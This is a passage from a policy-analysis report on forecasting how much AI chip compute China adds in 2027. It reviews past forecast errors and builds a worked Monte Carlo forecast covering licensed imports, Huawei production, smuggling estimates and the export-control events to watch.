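These three lessons are barely independent, since they all concern the same Chinese policy over about 18 months. Nvidia's August 2026 guidance erred in the opposite direction. It allowed for no H200s entering China, but Beijing admitted some that autumn. A forecaster who responded to the earlier mistakes by assuming that Beijing always refuses would have made the same error. The better correction is to give partial approval its own probability.

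Forecasters also repeatedly underestimated Chinese production. IFP's figure for 2026 was a little over half the current estimate, Grunewald's figure for Huawei was about a third of the current one, and most forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output were also too low. This was partly because forecasters gave too little weight to stockpiled parts and to Huawei's redesign of its chips. But all these comparisons rely on Epoch AI's estimates, which could be too high. If Huawei makes 500,000 H100e in 2026 instead of 880,000, Grunewald's forecast was too low by 200,000, not 580,000.

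Earlier estimates of Huawei's output were too low, but a forecaster who now raises every estimate to compensate may overshoot in 2027, because the stockpile of foreign memory has probably run out.

Forecasts of China's overall position show no similar pattern. *AI 2027* was close on the share of compute and on the lag, Grunewald was close on the 2026 total, and public tests have so far given little support to the predictions of a widening gap. A forecast of the total can be more accurate than forecasts of its parts because errors in different channels partly cancel, although in Grunewald's case they cancelled by chance. A forecaster who needs only China's total compute can therefore tolerate larger errors in each channel than a chipmaker who needs to know how many H200s it will sell.

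### How much a few forecasts can show

The sample is small and not random. It includes only forecasts published with numbers or clear claims. Chip buyers, cloud companies, banks and governments presumably make many more that they keep private. Grunewald contributed to four of the forecasts in the sample, partly because he publishes figures that other people can check. Publishing such figures is a reason to trust a forecaster more, even though it makes more of their mistakes visible.

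One surprising outcome is also weak evidence of anyone's skill. If someone makes seven independent forecasts, each with an 11% chance of a surprise, the chance of at least one surprise is 1 − 0.89⁷, or about 56%. Grunewald's H200 forecast would look badly calibrated only if similar misses kept happening.

Distinguishing a skilled forecaster from a guesser takes many resolved questions. Suppose a forecaster's 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, while a coin-flipper is right half the time. A test of skill needs about 37 resolved questions to have a 5% chance of passing the coin-flipper and an 80% chance of passing the skilled forecaster. The US government has taken about 6.7 export actions a year since January 2025. At one question per action, the test would take five and a half years, and a different president would be in office by then.

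Forecasts on narrower questions can be checked sooner. Each quarter, a forecaster could give probabilities for Nvidia's licensed revenue from China, the number of new licence requirements and whether the Affiliates Rule is in force, and record the source that will settle each question. The outcomes will tend to move together, because a single summit can change all three, so the 12 forecasts made in a year provide much less evidence than 12 independent ones would.

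## A worked forecast for China in 2027

This forecast estimates how many H100e of AI chips China will add to its mainland stock during 2027, using information up to 5 December 2026. The total includes licensed imports, imports that need no licence, Chinese production and smuggled chips. It does not subtract retired chips, and it excludes chips that stay in Hong Kong and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

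Nobody will publish an exact count, so the forecaster also has to name the sources that will settle the question. One workable rule uses whatever these sources have published by 30 June 2028:

- Epoch AI's median estimates of Huawei's output (divided by 0.8 to cover other Chinese chipmakers) and of smuggling
- the licensed China revenue that Nvidia and AMD report, converted at $27,000 per H200
- the median published estimate for cards that need no licence, which Nvidia may not report separately

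If any of these is missing, the question is void. Choosing a replacement afterwards would let the forecaster pick the most flattering one.

### Four policy states

The states in this forecast depend on how many licensed chips reach mainland China, regardless of which government or company limits the supply. All the weights and ranges are illustrative.

| State | Licensed chips reaching the mainland (H100e) | How it could happen | Weight |
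|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Under 50,000 | Nvidia's halt lasts, or Beijing keeps refusing | 54% |
| Limited | 50,000–400,000 | Beijing approves some batches, as it did from August 2026 | 27% |
| Open | 400,000–1.2 million | Beijing admits the Hong Kong chips, and new shipments follow | 9% |
| Unlisted | Any number | Washington approves a Blackwell chip or drops the HBM control, or a war cuts off Taiwan | 10% |

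The first three weights are the 60%, 30% and 10% given earlier to the possible fates of the H200s in Hong Kong, each multiplied by 0.9 to leave room for unlisted outcomes. The switching model gives a rough check. Sales to China were effectively closed for about 16 months, from the H20 ban in April 2025 to the first sizeable H200 deliveries in August 2026. At a reopening rate of 1/16 a month, the chance that they stay closed until the end of September 2027 is e^(−10/16), or about 54%. A later reopening would probably bring few chips before the end of the year. The check rests on a single closed period, so it can't justify choosing 54% over 40% or 65%.

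Washington could still block sales, but it hasn't been the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster. According to the trade site Forkast, however, Congress is advancing the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let lawmakers block such exports.

The limited state gets three times the weight of the open one because Beijing tends to make concessions in stages. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that "they won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once" (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).

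### A range for each channel

| Channel (H100e in 2027) | Closed | Limited | Open | Section with the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips | 5,000–50,000 | 50,000–400,000 | 400,000–1,200,000 | Estimating legal chip deliveries |
| Cards that need no licence | 60,000–600,000 | 60,000–600,000 | 60,000–600,000 | Estimating legal chip deliveries |
| Chinese production | 600,000–1,800,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Estimating stockpiles and domestic chip production |
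| Leftover foreign memory | 0–120,000 | 0–120,000 | 0–60,000 | Estimating stockpiles and domestic chip production |
| Smuggled chips | 240,000–1,500,000 | 220,000–1,375,000 | 160,000–1,000,000 | Estimating smuggled chips |

In the unlisted state, the forecaster draws only a total, between 500,000 and 8 million H100e, with each doubling equally likely.

**Licensed chips.** The top of the open range is the American cap of just under 1 million H200s plus some AMD chips. Most of these would come from the Hong Kong stock.

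The range for cards that need no licence is lower than the 300,000 to 900,000 H100e that Chinese companies ordered, because orders often exceed deliveries. The range is the same in every state because two effects work against each other. Buyers want these cards more when they can't get H200s, but a government that refuses H200s may refuse these cards too.

Memory limits Chinese AI chip production through about 2027, so the forecast range for it doesn't depend on whether Nvidia can sell to China. Epoch AI cites estimates that CXMT's HBM capacity will grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a year later. With steady growth and a five-month production delay, about 385,000 wafers would become finished chips in 2027, compared with roughly 100,000 in 2026. The model also has Huawei's share of CXMT's memory falling from 75% to 70%, so Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would rise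 from 121,000 H100e to about 430,000. If output of chips with slower or smuggled memory stays at 2026 levels, Huawei would make about 850,000 H100e and the whole country about 1.06 million, close to the middle of the range.

**Leftover foreign memory.** In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the stockpile in 2026. The upper limit of 120,000 allows for about three months of Ascend 910C output at the 2025 rate. In an open year, customers would need these older chips less, so the upper limit is half that.

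**Smuggled chips.** In a closed year, the middle of the range is 600,000 H100e, up from an estimated 480,000 in 2025 because smugglers now carry more powerful chips, though tighter enforcement limits the increase. The middle falls to 550,000 in a limited year and 400,000 in an open one, based on the earlier assumption that smuggling replaces 30% of lost imports.

### Running the simulation

Licensed chips follow a log-uniform distribution, which makes each doubling equally likely and keeps every draw inside its state. Leftover memory follows a uniform distribution. The other channels follow lognormal distributions whose ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Each lognormal has a median of √(low × high) and a standard deviation in logarithms of ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29.

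```
repeat 100,000 times:
    state = draw(closed 54%, limited 27%, open 9%, unlisted 10%)
    if state is unlisted:
        total = log_uniform(500,000, 8,000,000)
    else:
        licensed = log_uniform(range for state)
        cards    = lognormal(range for state)
        domestic = lognormal(range for state)
        leftover = uniform(range for state)
        smuggled = lognormal(range for state)
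        total = licensed + cards + domestic + leftover + smuggled
    store state and total
report the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, overall and for each state
```

Rounded to the nearest 100,000, the results are:

| State | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 2.0 | 1.3–3.2 |
| Limited | 2.1 | 1.4–3.3 |
| Open | 2.5 | 1.8–3.6 |
| Unlisted | 2.0 | 0.6–7.0 |
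| All states combined | 2.1 | 1.2–3.6 |

The three states overlap heavily because licensed H200s are a small part of China's supply and smuggling offsets some of the difference they make. If we draw one closed year and one open year at random, China has more compute in the closed year more than a quarter of the time. The median is therefore a reasonable summary here, unlike in the earlier example, where open and closed sales produced two separate peaks.

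For comparison, China probably added about 1.7 million H100e in 2026, including 1.1 million from Chinese production, 100,000 licensed H200s and, if smuggling matched 2025, 480,000 smuggled chips. Together with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, that makes a stock of about 3.5 million at the start of 2027. The median forecast would increase this stock 1.6-fold. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in the same year, China's share falls by more than a third.

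### From chips to months

At the end of 2027, China's stock would be about 5.5 million H100e in the median closed year and 6.0 million in the median open one. The ratio of the two, f in the delay formula, is 0.92. China's compute grows 1.6-fold in this forecast, and multiplying that by sixfold algorithmic gains would make G 9.6.

| Compared with an open year | Delay, compute only (G = 1.6) | Delay, with algorithmic gains (G = 9.6) |
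|---|---|---|
| Limited year | 1.7 months | 0.3 months |
| Closed year | 2.1 months | 0.4 months |
| Closed year and fewer rented chips | 2.9 months | 0.6 months |

The last row assumes that Chinese companies rent 1 million H100e abroad in the open year and lose 280,000 of those in the closed year, the net loss in the Malaysian example. Even then, a year without licensed H200s delays Chinese developers by two weeks to three months. The delay would mainly affect models released in 2028, because new chips take 6 to 16 months to influence a release.

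Outcomes not listed here could matter far more. A year with exports closed would leave China 3 to 16 months behind a path in which Washington approved a much stronger chip and China added 7 million H100e.

### Which input matters most

A forecaster can find out by fixing one input at each end of its range while the others vary as before.

| Input | Low setting | High setting | Median forecast (million H100e) |
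|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Bottom of each range | Top of each range | 1.7–2.9 |
| Chinese production | 600,000 | 1,800,000 | 1.6–2.8 |
| Cards that need no licence | 60,000 | 600,000 | 1.9–2.5 |
| State weights | 90% closed | 90% open | 2.0–2.5 |

Smuggling and Chinese production each move the median by about 1.2 million H100e. Going from near-certainty that sales stay closed to near-certainty that they open raises it by about 0.5 million, and shifting 30 percentage points of probability from closed to open adds only about 160,000. A week of work on memory production or customs records would therefore improve the forecast more than a week spent guessing what the two presidents will agree.

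The weights matter more for the top of the interval. If the unlisted state gets no weight, the 90% interval is 1.4 to 3.3 million. Doubling its weight to 20% raises the upper end to about 4.3 million.

The ranking also depends on the question. In a forecast of Nvidia's H200 sales, the state weights would matter more than anything else.

### Updating when news arrives

Four earlier signals show how often good news about chip sales led to deliveries.

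| Signal | What followed |
|---|---|
| July 2025: Washington agrees to let H20 sales resume | About 5,000 H20s |
| December 2025: President Trump allows H200 sales | No sales by late February, "minimal exports" by mid-July |
| December 2025 to May 2026: BIS licenses over 879,000 chips | About 100,000 sold by late October |
| July 2026: Beijing reportedly plans to allow limited H200 purchases | About 89,000 H100e sold in the quarter to October |

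The February figure comes from an enforcement official's testimony, reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The licence total, which includes AMD chips, comes from congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". The July signal comes from The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), which reports that Chinese companies had to tell officials how many chips they wanted and why.

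Suppose a news agency reports in January 2027 that Beijing will again approve H200 purchases. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's weight by the chance of that news in that state, then rescales the products so they add up to 100%.

The record since July 2025 covers three half-years. A report that Beijing would allow a round of purchases appeared in the one limited half-year but in neither of the two closed ones. With so few cases, a common correction is to add one imaginary case with such a report and one without it to each group. The chance of a report is then (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2), or 25%, in a closed half-year and (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 67%, in a limited one. The example also uses 67% for the open state.

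| State | Weight before | Chance of the news | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 54% | 25% | 0.135 | 32% |
| Limited | 27% | 67% | 0.180 | 43% |
| Open | 9% | 67% | 0.060 | 14% |
| Unlisted | 10% | 45% (assumed) | 0.045 | 11% |

The chance of a limited or open year rises from 36% to 57%. Average licensed imports across the three states rise from 135,000 to 204,000 H100e, but the median for China's total rises only from 2.10 million to 2.15 million H100e.

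The result depends heavily on how the forecaster codes the record. Beijing also selectively approved imports in early 2026, and few chips followed. If the forecaster counts that as the same kind of news, the chance of seeing such news in the closed state rises from 25% to 50%, and the closed state keeps 49% of the weight instead of 32%.

The three half-years suggest leaving the weights unchanged when Washington approves more H200s, because it has already licensed far more than China has received. American officials announced openings or issued licences in both closed half-years but made no new opening in the limited one. Applying the same method to American announcements would therefore imply that another one makes deliveries less likely, but three half-years are too few to support that conclusion.

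### Dates to watch

| Date | Event | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2026 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee | Enforcement and American licences |
| December 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | All the state weights |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule both end | The closed and unlisted weights |
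| 18 January 2027 | Comments on the November remote-access rule close | Rented compute |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving large Chinese customers need licences | Rented compute and smuggling |
| No date | Beijing decides on the H200s in Hong Kong | The limited and open weights |

**The Trump–Xi talks.** The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting didn't mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips remain unresolved. Beijing has promised to retaliate against new American curbs. The two sides extended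 their truce in September and will probably extend it again in Miami.

A summit can still lead to an easing of export controls, but chips may not follow quickly. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the December 2025 permission for H200s to the presidents' meeting in South Korea that October. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that licensed chips still weren't moving four months after the presidents met in Beijing, although a few had arrived in August.

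BIS can still amend the November rule after reading the comments. The legal argument is partly about how far export law reaches. Since 2009, BIS had held that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, and the new rule narrows that position, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The February deadline affects rented chips, which this question excludes, but it could also increase smuggling. If Chinese companies lost 420,000 H100e of rentals, as in the Malaysian example, and replaced 30% of that compute with smuggled chips, China's added compute would rise by about 126,000 H100e, or 6% of the median forecast. Political pressure for enforcement is growing. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that computers containing its chips were being smuggled.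 *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

Since Nvidia's halt, H200 sales to China can reopen only if both Beijing and Nvidia decide to allow them. A forecaster should wait for evidence of both decisions before raising the probability of the open state by much. The first sign could be a report that buyers have received import approvals. Nvidia's next quarterly results would show whether it has resumed licensed sales, but chips it already holds in Hong Kong could reach the mainland before any revenue appears.
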